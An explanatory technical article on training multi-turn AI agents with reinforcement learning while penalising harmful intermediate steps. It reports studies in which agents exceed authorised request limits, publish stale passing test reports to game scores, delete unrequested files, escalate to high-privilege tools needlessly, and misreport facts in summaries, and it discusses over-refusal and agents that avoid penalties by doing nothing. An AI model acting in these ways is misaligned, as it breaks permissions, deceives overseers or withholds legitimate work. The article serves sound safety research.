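# Penalising harmful intermediate actions when training agents with multi-turn reinforcement learning

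## How agents are trained by reinforcement and why success can reinforce harm

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over several turns. In each turn it calls a tool, runs a command or clicks something on a screen, then reads the result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make behaviour from the high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent's score usually depends only on the end result, such as whether the tests pass or a refund is in the database. The end result is easy to check, but an agent that deletes somebody's files before passing the tests gets the same score as one that doesn't. Techniques that penalise harmful intermediate actions subtract from the training signal when an attempt contains such a step, and some also add credit for steps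 that make real progress. Either change can make the agent less able to finish its tasks.

A trajectory, also called a rollout, is the full record of one attempt, including every observation, every action and the final result. A turn is one action by the agent together with the environment's response, so a coding agent that opens a log, edits a file and runs the test suite has taken three turns. The outcome reward is a single number given at the end of the trajectory, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. A violation is an action that breaks a stated rule, permission or safety requirement, whether or not the task succeeds. A corrupt success is a trajectory that reaches the correct final state but includes at least one violation.

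### From reward to update

The training algorithms at issue belong to the policy-gradient family. The policy is the model regarded as a probability distribution: given everything that has happened so far, how likely is each possible next action? Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimator of the update as an average, over sampled steps, of

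∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the action turned out than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage scales the update. REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, uses the raw return as the advantage, so with rewards of 1 and 0 a failed attempt contributes nothing to the update. If the algorithm subtracts a positive baseline, a failed attempt has a negative advantage, and the update makes the actions that led to it less likely.

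Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm, has the model produce a group of outputs for each question (64 in its own experiments), scores them all, and computes for output i

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Plain GRPO then copies Aᵢ to every token the model wrote in that output. In *DeepSeekMath*, an output was one written solution to a maths problem, where this is crude but tolerable. An agent's trajectory may run to thirty turns, and the turn that fixed the bug gets the same Aᵢ as the turn that wiped a directory. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this as treating the task as a bandit problem, in which the whole trajectory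 counts as a single decision with a single payoff. This leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, computes a separate advantage for each step. It trains a value function V(s), which predicts from the situation at any step how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage of step t is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the reward at that step plus the prediction after it (discounted by a factor γ), minus the prediction before it. PPO also clips its updates, which removes any further gain from moving an action's probability more than, say, 20% away from its value at sampling time. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the value function is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and that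 it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward. Dropping it leaves two sets of weights in memory instead of the three PPO needs, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

A value function would not by itself prevent violations from being reinforced. It predicts the outcome reward, so it accounts for damage only if that reward includes a term for it. Without such a term, a destructive command that makes success more likely raises V and so receives its own positive advantage.

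### Four attempts at one repair

Suppose an agent has to repair a broken program, and the training run samples a group of four rollouts.

| Rollout | Result | Route | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | clean | 1 | +1 |
| B | succeeds | runs a destructive command | 1 | +1 |
| C | fails | clean | 0 | −1 |
| D | fails | runs a destructive command | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are ±1. This is the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) uses the same definition for multi-turn agents. Dividing by one less than the group size would give advantages of ±0.87, with the same signs.

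B's destructive command gets the same +1 as B's patch and diagnosis of the fault. C broke nothing, but every step it took gets −1, including any sensible ones before it failed.

D's destructive command gets −1, so if B and D ran the same command in similar situations, the two pushes roughly cancel. Outcome-only training reinforces whatever goes together with success inside a group, so its effect on a violation depends on whether the violation helps. When deleting a failing test or using somebody else's credentials makes success more likely, violations are more common in the successful rollouts, and training reinforces them on balance. This effect is stronger on hard tasks. If B had been the only rollout to succeed, the mean would be 0.25 and B's advantage +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others. The push towards the group's only successful route, including its destructive command, would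 then be 1.7 times as strong as before.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, measured what happens when violations can increase reward. A Qwen3.5 agent with 4 billion parameters had to complete jobs using local computation and requests to an external service. Its instructions stated how many requests it was authorised to make, but the interface allowed more, and more requests meant more finished work. GRPO training on task reward alone raised the share of attempts with a violation from 27.1% to 75.0%, over 48 attempts per model. Safe completion, which means finishing the task with no violation anywhere in the trajectory, fell from 72.9% to 25.0%. Every attempt before and after training reached the minimum goal, so violations account for the entire fall. The amount of real work, which Shen verified separately from the reward, rose from 0.675 to 0.908.

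The reward measured output correctly, and the agent did get better at producing it. When Shen lifted the restriction and tested the same agents with full authorisation, real work also rose, from 0.834 to 0.999, so a developer who tracked output on held-out tasks would have seen only improvement. The model already overstepped its allowance in about a quarter of attempts before this training, so the training mostly amplified an existing tendency, although Shen also found violations on individual tasks where the starting model had shown none. The setting is artificial because Shen built the tasks so that some violation always earns more than the best compliant strategy, and we can infer little from the rates about how often ordinary training data has that property.

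In failed rollouts the same copying produces the opposite error, penalising good steps. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied agents that answer questions by searching a document collection over several rounds. They counted a penalised intermediate step as probably correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a rollout that reached the right answer. By this proxy, 43.97% of the penalised steps of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, were probably correct. The error was more common in the early rounds, where a later mistake easily hides a useful contribution. A violation penalty subtracted from B's total reward would cause the same problem, because it would lower the advantage of B's sound patch along with that of the destructive command.

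### Groups that produce no update

GRPO's training signal comes entirely from reward differences within a group. If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so to avoid dividing by zero, implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero by rule, as in *TRCA* (2026), a method for assigning credit within long tasks.

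Such zero-variance groups are common. Zhai and Wang ran Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with eight rollouts per task. Every rollout failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14, and over 60 iterations of training the share of such groups averaged about 40%. These groups waste computation and also shrink the gradient for the whole batch. The loss is averaged over all trajectories, so if half of them have zero advantage, the gradient is half what the other half would give alone. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes one remedy used in large GRPO systems, dynamic sampling, which discards a zero-variance group and draws another.

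For harmful actions, the groups in which every rollout succeeds matter most. An agent that solves a task nine times out of ten will succeed in all eight rollouts of a group about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Training neither encourages nor discourages any destructive commands in those rollouts, so a habit that the agent picked up earlier can survive much further training. Dynamic sampling doesn't help, because it discards these groups, where clean and corrupt successes would be easiest to compare. Adding a term for violations to the reward would make these groups informative.

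### How common corrupt success is

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted corrupt successes on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. The agent talks to a simulated customer, has a written company policy to follow, and changes records in a database. They ran three models as agents on the airline and retail tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 read each transcript with the policy and the expected actions beside it. From its verdicts they computed a gated utility:

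U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and 0 otherwise. Each I represents one of six checks, and is 1 if the run passes it and 0 otherwise. The checks are whether the agent followed policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's stated wishes, and answered the customer's direct questions. If any of these values is 0, the product is 0.

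| Model | Domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

The gate changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. On retail tasks, Mistral has a higher plain success rate than Kimi but a lower gated one. The gate also lowers reliability, measured as success in all four trials of a task. GPT-5 achieved this on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% without a violation in any trial. The study appeared in March 2026 and the three models came out between August and December 2025, so these rates are for agents about a year old.

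The reliability of the counts depends on the judge, GPT-5. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model, which suggests that the judge raised few false alarms. The check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, and some of the transcripts GPT-5 graded were its own.

Many of these violations were false or unsupported statements rather than forbidden acts. In one GPT-5 run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as Gold. The run scored 1 because the agent had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. The agent's actions or decisions breached policy in 13 of GPT-5's 32 airline cases and 23 of Mistral's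 63, and some of these breaches were needless transfers to a human. The gate gives a needless transfer the same weight as a forbidden cancellation, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. The table therefore does not show that a quarter of GPT-5's successes did damage.

The count also depends on which rules it includes. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool that extracts every explicit rule from an agent's instructions and checks transcripts against them. In one airline run on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cancelled the two conflicting bookings as the customer wanted and got a perfect score. The tool flagged nine faults in the run: four subjective or overly polite phrases, four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, and a failure to look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.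 Few developers would want to penalise an overly polite phrase as heavily as a wrongly cancelled reservation.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checked what coding agents had changed by comparing the files in a repository before and after each run. On file-management tasks, the open-source agent framework smolagents, using GPT-5 as its model, deleted files it had not been asked to delete in 24% of runs. OpenHands, another framework, did so in 16.5% of runs with the same model. Neither made unrequested deletions on code-generation tasks. A model acting as judge found that OpenHands with GPT-5 also made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, in 10% of the file-management runs. These percentages include both failed and successful runs, so they are violation rates, not rates of corrupt success.

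### Success, violations and refusals as separate measures

The four repair attempts have a success rate of 50%, a violation rate of 50% and a safe-completion rate of 25%, since only A succeeds without running a destructive command. If both destructive commands had occurred in the failed attempts, the success and violation rates would be the same, but the safe-completion rate would be 50%. If both had occurred in the successful attempts, it would be zero. The safe-completion rate therefore can't be calculated from the other two rates and has to be measured by checking each attempt for both success and violations.

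Combining the rates into one score loses more information. Success rate minus violation rate is zero both for the four repair attempts and for an agent that refuses every task. The second agent avoids violations by doing little or nothing, which designers of penalties call the inaction trap. To detect this, an evaluation needs a third measure, over-refusal, defined to distinguish it from incompetence.

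For each trajectory, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, record whether the agent achieved the authorised objective, with correct tool arguments and a correct final state, and separately whether it proposed or carried out a forbidden side effect. They count a trajectory as over-refusal only if the agent failed to complete an authorised task and had refused, stopped, given an answer nobody could act on or avoided a necessary step when some safe action would still have led to completion. Getting the work wrong does not count as over-refusal unless the trajectory shows that the agent misjudged a risk or a permission.

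The benchmark takes one workflow and independently varies whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 also blocked 99.5% but completed 58.7%, so blocking that many unauthorised actions did not require refusing so many authorised tasks. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed completed 90.2% and blocked 66.4%. The small model SmolLM3-3B scored 78.7% on safety, higher than the modified Qwen, but completed only 4.6% of the risky-looking authorised tasks. It completed few tasks of any kind, and a model that can barely use its tools will seldom manage to take unauthorised actions.

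Measuring task success separately from violations matters more when training includes a penalty. An agent can reduce its expected penalty by completing tasks without violations or by attempting less, and the violation rate falls in both cases.

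## A penalty at the end of the episode: workflows with profitable violations

The simplest way to penalise violations is to subtract a fixed amount from the final reward if any step of the attempt broke a rule. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same. Shen tested this on tasks where training on task reward alone had raised the violation rate from 27.1% to 75.0%. When the same starting model was trained with the penalty, the rate fell to 8.3%, and the model still got better at the work it had permission to do.

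### Tasks in which a violation pays

In every task in these experiments, the agent can reach the goal without breaking a rule, but some violation that the tools allow earns more reward than any compliant strategy. Shen calls this combination a reward–context conflict. If V_c is the highest reward available without a violation and V_s is the highest available with one, then V_s > V_c.

This inequality is hard to establish because it covers every compliant strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. Where V_c can't be computed exactly, Shen computes an upper bound on it, for example by ignoring the order in which jobs depend on one another, which can only increase the amount of work possible. A script then commits a violation using the agent's own tools. If the script earns more than the bound, the conflict is certain. The evaluation also uses the bound, counting an attempt as a certified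 profitable violation only if it broke a rule and earned more than any compliant attempt could.

The API tasks limit requests to an external service. The environment keeps a running total, and a call breaks the rule if it takes the total over the authorised allowance. Spreading calls over several accounts doesn't avoid the limit, and a billing credit changes the invoice but not the usage history. In the validation tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. Any edit to the software makes earlier reports stale, but the interface still lets the agent publish an old one that passed. An excess request produces real work, whereas publishing a stale report raises the score without repairing anything. In both cases a fixed program checks the recorded history, so an agent can't erase a violation by correcting it afterwards.

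Each API task also has a twin with the same jobs, tools and scoring but a larger allowance. An agent that had only learned to send fewer requests would do badly on the twin.

### How large the penalty must be

The training reward is

R(τ) = R_task(τ) − λ · I(τ)

where τ is the trajectory and I(τ) is 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise. Compliant attempts keep their full reward, so the best of them still earns V_c. Every violating attempt loses λ, so the best of those now earns V_s − λ. The compliant optimum wins exactly when V_c > V_s − λ, that is, when

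λ > V_s − V_c

The penalty has to be larger than the gap between the best violation's reward and the best compliant attempt's reward. In one billing workflow, the best compliant reward was 0.87 and a scripted violation earned 0.91. In a financial-report task, an agent earned 1.000 by publishing a stale report, when no compliant attempt could have earned more than 0.947. Shen set λ to 1, and the gap can't be larger than that if scores lie between 0 and 1.

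*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves an older result of the same kind. It treats an unsafe state as a trap where the agent receives a reward of −C at every later step, and shows that with a large enough C the optimal policy always takes safe actions. A designer who can't calculate the gap can use *ROSARL* (2023), which estimates the necessary penalty as the agent learns, or Constrained GRPO, which adjusts λ during training.

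*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against penalties of this type because, if the reward has no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. That objection doesn't apply to bounded task rewards like these. The binary form has another weakness, because only the first violation lowers the reward. An agent loses λ whether it goes one request over its allowance or a hundred, so once it has broken the limit, its best course is to take as much as it can.

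### The four repair attempts with a penalty

The calculation for GRPO's update differs from the condition on λ because the update depends on the attempts sampled, not on the best attempts an agent could make.

Of the four repair attempts, the clean success A and the corrupt success B both earn 1, so the gap between the best violating and best compliant reward is zero, and any positive λ makes the clean repair optimal. With the penalty, the four rewards are 1, 1 − λ, 0 and −λ. Their mean is (1 − λ)/2 and their standard deviation is √(1 + λ²)/2, which gives these advantages:

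| λ | A: clean success | B: corrupt success | C: clean failure | D: failure with violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 | +1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 |
| 10 | +1.09 | −0.90 | +0.90 | −1.09 |

At λ = 0.5, the clean repair is already the optimum, but B's advantage is still +0.45, so the update makes everything B did more likely, including the destructive command. However, D also ran a destructive command, and its advantage is −1.34. If the two commands were the same and came in similar situations, the advantages add up to −0.89, which makes the command less likely overall. Without a penalty, they cancelled out.

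B's advantage turns negative only when λ exceeds 1. Training then makes B's correct diagnosis and sound patch less likely, along with its destructive command. It also makes everything C did more likely, including its mistakes, even though C never fixed the program. Raising λ further mainly reduces the influence of the task reward. It doesn't make the updates much stronger, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With a very large λ, the advantages approach +1 for clean attempts and −1 for the others, whether or not they succeed. One way to avoid penalising B's good steps is to apply the penalty only to the offending action, as *RLVP* (2026) does.

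The value of λ at which B's advantage changes sign depends on the rest of the group. If a share p of the rollouts succeed and a share q contain a violation, the mean reward is p − λq. B's reward of 1 − λ equals that mean when

λ = (1 − p)/(1 − q)

When half the attempts succeed and half contain a violation, this threshold is 1. If B had been the only success, it would be 1.5. A corrupt success therefore needs a larger penalty on hard tasks before its advantage turns negative. If all four attempts had succeeded and only B had violated, any positive λ would give the three clean attempts an advantage of +0.58 and B an advantage of −1.73. Outcome-only training learns nothing from such a group. If every attempt contains a violation, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean.

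### Results on the API tasks

Shen trained the same Qwen3.5-4B model under both rewards, without demonstrations of compliant work.

| | Starting model | Task-trained | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted permission** | | | |
| Attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Certified profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work | .675 | .908 | .689 |
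| **Expanded permission** | | | |
| Real work | .834 | .999 | .965 |
| Attempts with all work done | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

Under restricted permission, the task-trained agent scored .908 on real work and the safety-trained agent scored .689. In 70.8% of its attempts, the task-trained agent earned more than any compliant attempt could, so a compliant agent was bound to produce less, and the gap doesn't show a loss of skill. The penalty's effect on skill is easier to see under expanded permission, where the extra requests are legitimate. There the safety-trained agent did .965 of the work and finished everything in 43 of 48 attempts, while the task-trained agent did .999 and finished everything in 47. Both agents were well ahead of the starting model. In one pair of runs, the safety-trained agent made 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the large one, with no violations. This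 is good evidence that it had learned to follow the stated limit.

Under restricted permission, it does hardly more real work than the starting model, so nearly all the improvement there is in compliance. Each figure comes from one trained model per condition, with two attempts at each of 24 tasks, so another training run could give somewhat different numbers.

At λ = 1, with scores between 0 and 1, an agent that does nothing earns at least as much as the most successful violator. This creates a risk of the inaction trap, but the safety-trained agent still reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, probably because the starting model already did. When most groups contain productive attempts without violations, an idle attempt earns a below-average reward. On tasks that a model can rarely complete without violations, the same penalty could well teach it to stop trying.

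On the validation tasks, where the shortcut corrupts the score itself, the penalty kept the agent making real repairs. The task-trained agent committed a violation in all 48 restricted attempts and achieved .072 of the real repairs, while the safety-trained agent committed none and achieved .808. Safety training still did not make the agent better at repairs than the starting model. In the version with expanded permission, the safety-trained agent scored .813, the starting model .926 and the task-trained agent .208.

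### Rare conflicts and acquired habits

Shen found that keeping such tasks rare in the training data delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them. The experiment mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones and trained agents on task reward alone. After 64 training cases, an agent that had seen conflicts in 25% of them committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted API attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on conflict tasks. The difference disappeared with further training, and after 128 updates the agent trained on the 25% mixture reached 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts).

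The penalty was also less effective at removing violations than at preventing them. Shen took an agent that task reward had already taught to violate, and continued its training with and without the penalty. On the API tasks, the agent trained without it committed a violation in 44 of 48 attempts, and the one trained with it in 34. On tasks that involve allocating a budget over several periods, the counts were 43 and 31. Authorised work barely changed on the API tasks (.995 against 1.000) and improved on allocation (.767 against .661). However, about 70% of API attempts still contained a violation, compared with 8.3% when the penalty was there from the start.

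One possible reason, which Shen doesn't test, is that GRPO has few compliant attempts to reinforce. If 44 in 48 attempts contain a violation, all eight rollouts in a group will contain one about half the time (0.917⁸ ≈ 0.50). In those groups the penalty cancels out of the advantage calculation, and training continues on task reward alone.

### Whether compliance carries over to new rules

The rules in the API and allocation tasks limit resources. Shen took agents trained only on those tasks and tested them on workflows with a different kind of rule. The agent must process some data and publish a correct result, but halfway through, the owner changes the validation rule or withdraws an approval. The result is still correct, but the agent may publish it only with a fresh report and a new approval. In one run, the task-trained agent published with the superseded approval, while the safety-trained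 agent obtained a new report and approval before publishing.

| Safe completion | Starting model | Task-trained | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Changing evidence and data permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Changing evidence, as financial settlement | 56.3% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Changing evidence, as public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

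The starting model scored 67.2%. Task-only training lowered this to 53.1%, while penalised training raised it to 89.1%. The 36-point gap between the two trained results therefore consists of 14 points of damage that penalised training avoided and 22 points of improvement on the starting model. That improvement shows transfer from one kind of rule to another, and every agent did all the required work on these tasks. The gain is smaller when the agent also has to keep track of which data an outside vendor may process.

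Transfer in the other direction was weaker. After training only on validation tasks, the safety-trained agent committed a violation in 39 of 62 attempts at new allocation tasks, compared with 46 for the task-trained agent and 39 for the starting model. The penalty prevented the increase in violations seen in the task-trained agent, but did not measurably improve how the agent handled budgets.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this kind of transfer is inherently difficult. They compare the mapping from a task to the best way of doing it with the mapping from a task to the best safe way of doing it. A mapping's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which its output changes with its input, and a mapping with a high constant is harder to learn from examples. For a class of linear control problems, they prove that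 the safe mapping's constant is at least a certain multiple of the ordinary one's. This multiple can be arbitrarily large, but for some systems it is below one, so the theorem doesn't establish that the safe mapping has the higher constant. In their simulations, it always did.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks. GPT-5.2's instructions included safety requirements in one condition but not in the other. On tasks from the training set, Llama's error was about the same in both conditions (16.48 and 15.77). On new tasks, its error was 25.94 when GPT-5.2 had been given the safety requirements and 16.93 when it hadn't.

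The two sets of results are compatible. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, and say their work doesn't cover learning by interaction. They measured error as distance from the teacher's actions, so a student that found a different safe route would still score badly. The most important difference may be what the agents could read. Shen's agents had the current rules in their instructions or in messages from the owner, so they had to transfer a habit of checking and obeying the rules. Slutzky and colleagues list their student's inputs as the task, the browser pages and its past commands. The student didn't have the teacher's safety requirements, so it had to infer from examples what safety would mean in each new task. Shen's results are therefore weak evidence about unwritten rules.

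*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) also reports better safety compliance in several robot planning domains after fine-tuning and GRPO, but the test it describes uses new problems from those same domains.

### Multiplying completion by safety: SCOPE

A designer can also multiply the task reward by a safety score. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, define such a reward for SCOPE, an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. (The τ-bench study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas has the same main title.) The reward is

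r = r_c · r_s

where r_c is the degree of completion, from 0 to 1, and r_s is 1 if the agent triggered no hazard at any step and 0 if it triggered one. The hazards include deceptive pop-ups, phishing pages and malicious instructions hidden in files. A detector checks after every step, so an agent can't trigger a hazard and then restore the screen.

For the four repair attempts, the product gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. B's corrupt success earns no reward, and there is no λ to choose. Clean failure never earns more than corrupt success, so the agent has less incentive to do nothing than it would with a subtracted penalty above 1. But C and D have the same advantage, so a violation in a failed attempt brings no extra penalty. If no attempt at a task succeeds cleanly, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from the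 group, even if half the attempts did damage. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that multiplying by zero raises a negative reward, which can't happen here because r_c is never negative.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI reward, used for single answers from GPT-5, that multiplies helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. Because the safety score is graded, a borderline answer loses part of its reward and only a severe violation loses all of it.

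SCOPE's results provide little evidence about the product as a reinforcement signal, because Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on capability tasks, with no injected hazards. The safety behaviour came from earlier supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated 2,199 ordinary successes, 460 attempts that avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. They used the product's two conditions to filter this training set, including attempts at hazard tasks only if they were both successful and safe. In the reinforcement stage, they calculated the advantage as r minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, and split it equally among an attempt's steps so that long attempts didn't outweigh short ones.

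| | Task success (OSWorld) | Attack avoidance (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the starting model | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

Training on task success alone thus lowered attack avoidance by two points, while in Shen's experiments it nearly tripled the violation rate. This is probably because SCOPE's tasks had no hazards for the agent to gain from triggering, whereas Shen's always offered a profitable violation. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found similar persistence with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts. Across four models, 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. But across all the training recipes, safer models tended to be less helpful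 (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once produced results on the same trade-off line.

The attack-avoidance figure also needs careful interpretation. OS-BLIND gives agents instructions that look harmless but would cause harm if carried out, and records whether the harm occurred. An agent scores equally well by working around the danger, by refusing, or by failing for some unrelated reason. When Kang and colleagues left out the 81 refusals, avoidance fell from 66.30% to 13.00% and task success rose to 53.19%. When they replaced the examples of safe continuation with more refusals, avoidance stayed at 66.70% but task success fell to 43.21%. Most of the measured gain therefore depends on those refusals, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent stopped when it could have continued safely.

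### An ordered reward for using no more privilege than necessary

Some choices are undesirable without being forbidden. An agent asked to change one setting may have permission to use an administrator's override even though an ordinary tool would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary and three high-privilege tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool while ordinary ones remained untried in 64.9% of scenarios. Errors made this more likely: GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but in 35 it used one after two ordinary tools had failed.

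Training agents to refuse harmful requests didn't reduce their needless use of high-privilege tools. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its needless use of these tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This failure to transfer is understandable, since the tasks don't call for refusal.

Yang, Bu and colleagues therefore trained on a reward that ranks whole attempts:

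| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tries every ordinary tool before using a high-privilege one | 0.3 |
| Any other attempt without premature escalation | 0.1 |
| Uses a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one | −1 |

The reward also includes small adjustments for length and efficiency. A group with one attempt of each kind has a mean reward of 0.1, and the advantages are +1.25, +0.28, 0 and −1.53. Escalating as a last resort scores better than giving up, which a single penalty on every high-privilege call would not ensure. Giving up still scores much better than finishing the job by premature escalation. Under this formula, an agent that calls no tool at all also earns 0.1.

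After supervised fine-tuning on 1,994 example trajectories and then GRPO, needless high-privilege use fell to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B, 39.71% for Qwen3-4B and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length. Without the supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version's reward collapsed towards zero, apparently because it produced too few valid attempts to learn from. General ability declined only slightly. Qwen3-4B had the largest drop, from 79.38 to 76.06 on a test of tool selection and from 95.23 to 93.25 on school mathematics, while Qwen3-8B hardly changed.

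These tests don't show whether the trained models escalate to a high-privilege tool when they have to. In both training and evaluation, an ordinary tool always worked on the second call, so an agent could finish every task without escalating.

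## A limit on violations with a weight that adjusts itself: Constrained GRPO

A fixed penalty is guaranteed to make compliance optimal only if it exceeds the gap between the highest reward achievable with violations and the highest achievable without them, and for most tasks nobody can calculate that gap. A designer can instead set a limit on how often violations may occur and let the training algorithm search for a penalty that keeps them within that limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) added this search to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They found that its success depends on whether the advantage calculation combines reward and violations before or after normalising them.

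### The limit and the multiplier

A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of reinforcement learning: an agent observes a state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost with an upper limit. If J_R(π) is the average reward under policy π and J_C(π) is the average cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

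Girgis and colleagues set the cost of a trajectory to 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. J_C is then the violation rate, and d = 0.01 allows violations in 1% of trajectories.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. When the violation rate is above d, the bracket is positive, so a larger λ lowers L. When the rate is below d, a smaller λ does. One round of training goes like this:

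1. Sample a batch of trajectories and record the reward and cost of each.
2. Average the costs to estimate J_C.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size α controls how fast λ moves.
4. Compute the advantages with the new λ and update the policy.

With α = 0.05 and d = 0.2, an average cost of 0.5 raises λ by 0.015, and an average cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. If d were zero, λ could never fall, because a violation rate can't be negative.

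Girgis and colleagues also make the weights sum to 1. They use a softmax function to compute the reward's weight λ_R and each constraint's weight λ_k from unrestricted numbers that training adjusts. If the policy keeps violating a constraint, that constraint's weight therefore rises and the reward's weight falls. The constraint can dominate the update without its weight growing indefinitely. With a single constraint of weight λ_C, the ratio λ_C/λ_R corresponds to the fixed λ in Shen's experiments.

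### Combining before or after normalising

The obvious way to use these weights in GRPO is to compute one score per rollout, S = λ_R·R − λ_C·C, and then subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation as usual. Girgis and colleagues prove that the resulting advantage equals

A = (λ_R·σ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − (λ_C·σ_C/σ_S)·Z_C

Here σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations within the group of the reward, the cost and the combined score. Z_R and Z_C are the reward and cost after normalising each on its own. Combining first therefore multiplies each weight by its component's standard deviation divided by that of the mixture. These factors differ from group to group, and σ_S itself depends on all the weights, so changing one weight also alters the influence of the others. Normalising each component first and then combining gives

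A = λ_R·Z_R − λ_C·Z_C

and the weights apply exactly as set.

Take a group of eight rollouts in which four succeed, one of the successes contains a violation, and both weights are 0.5.

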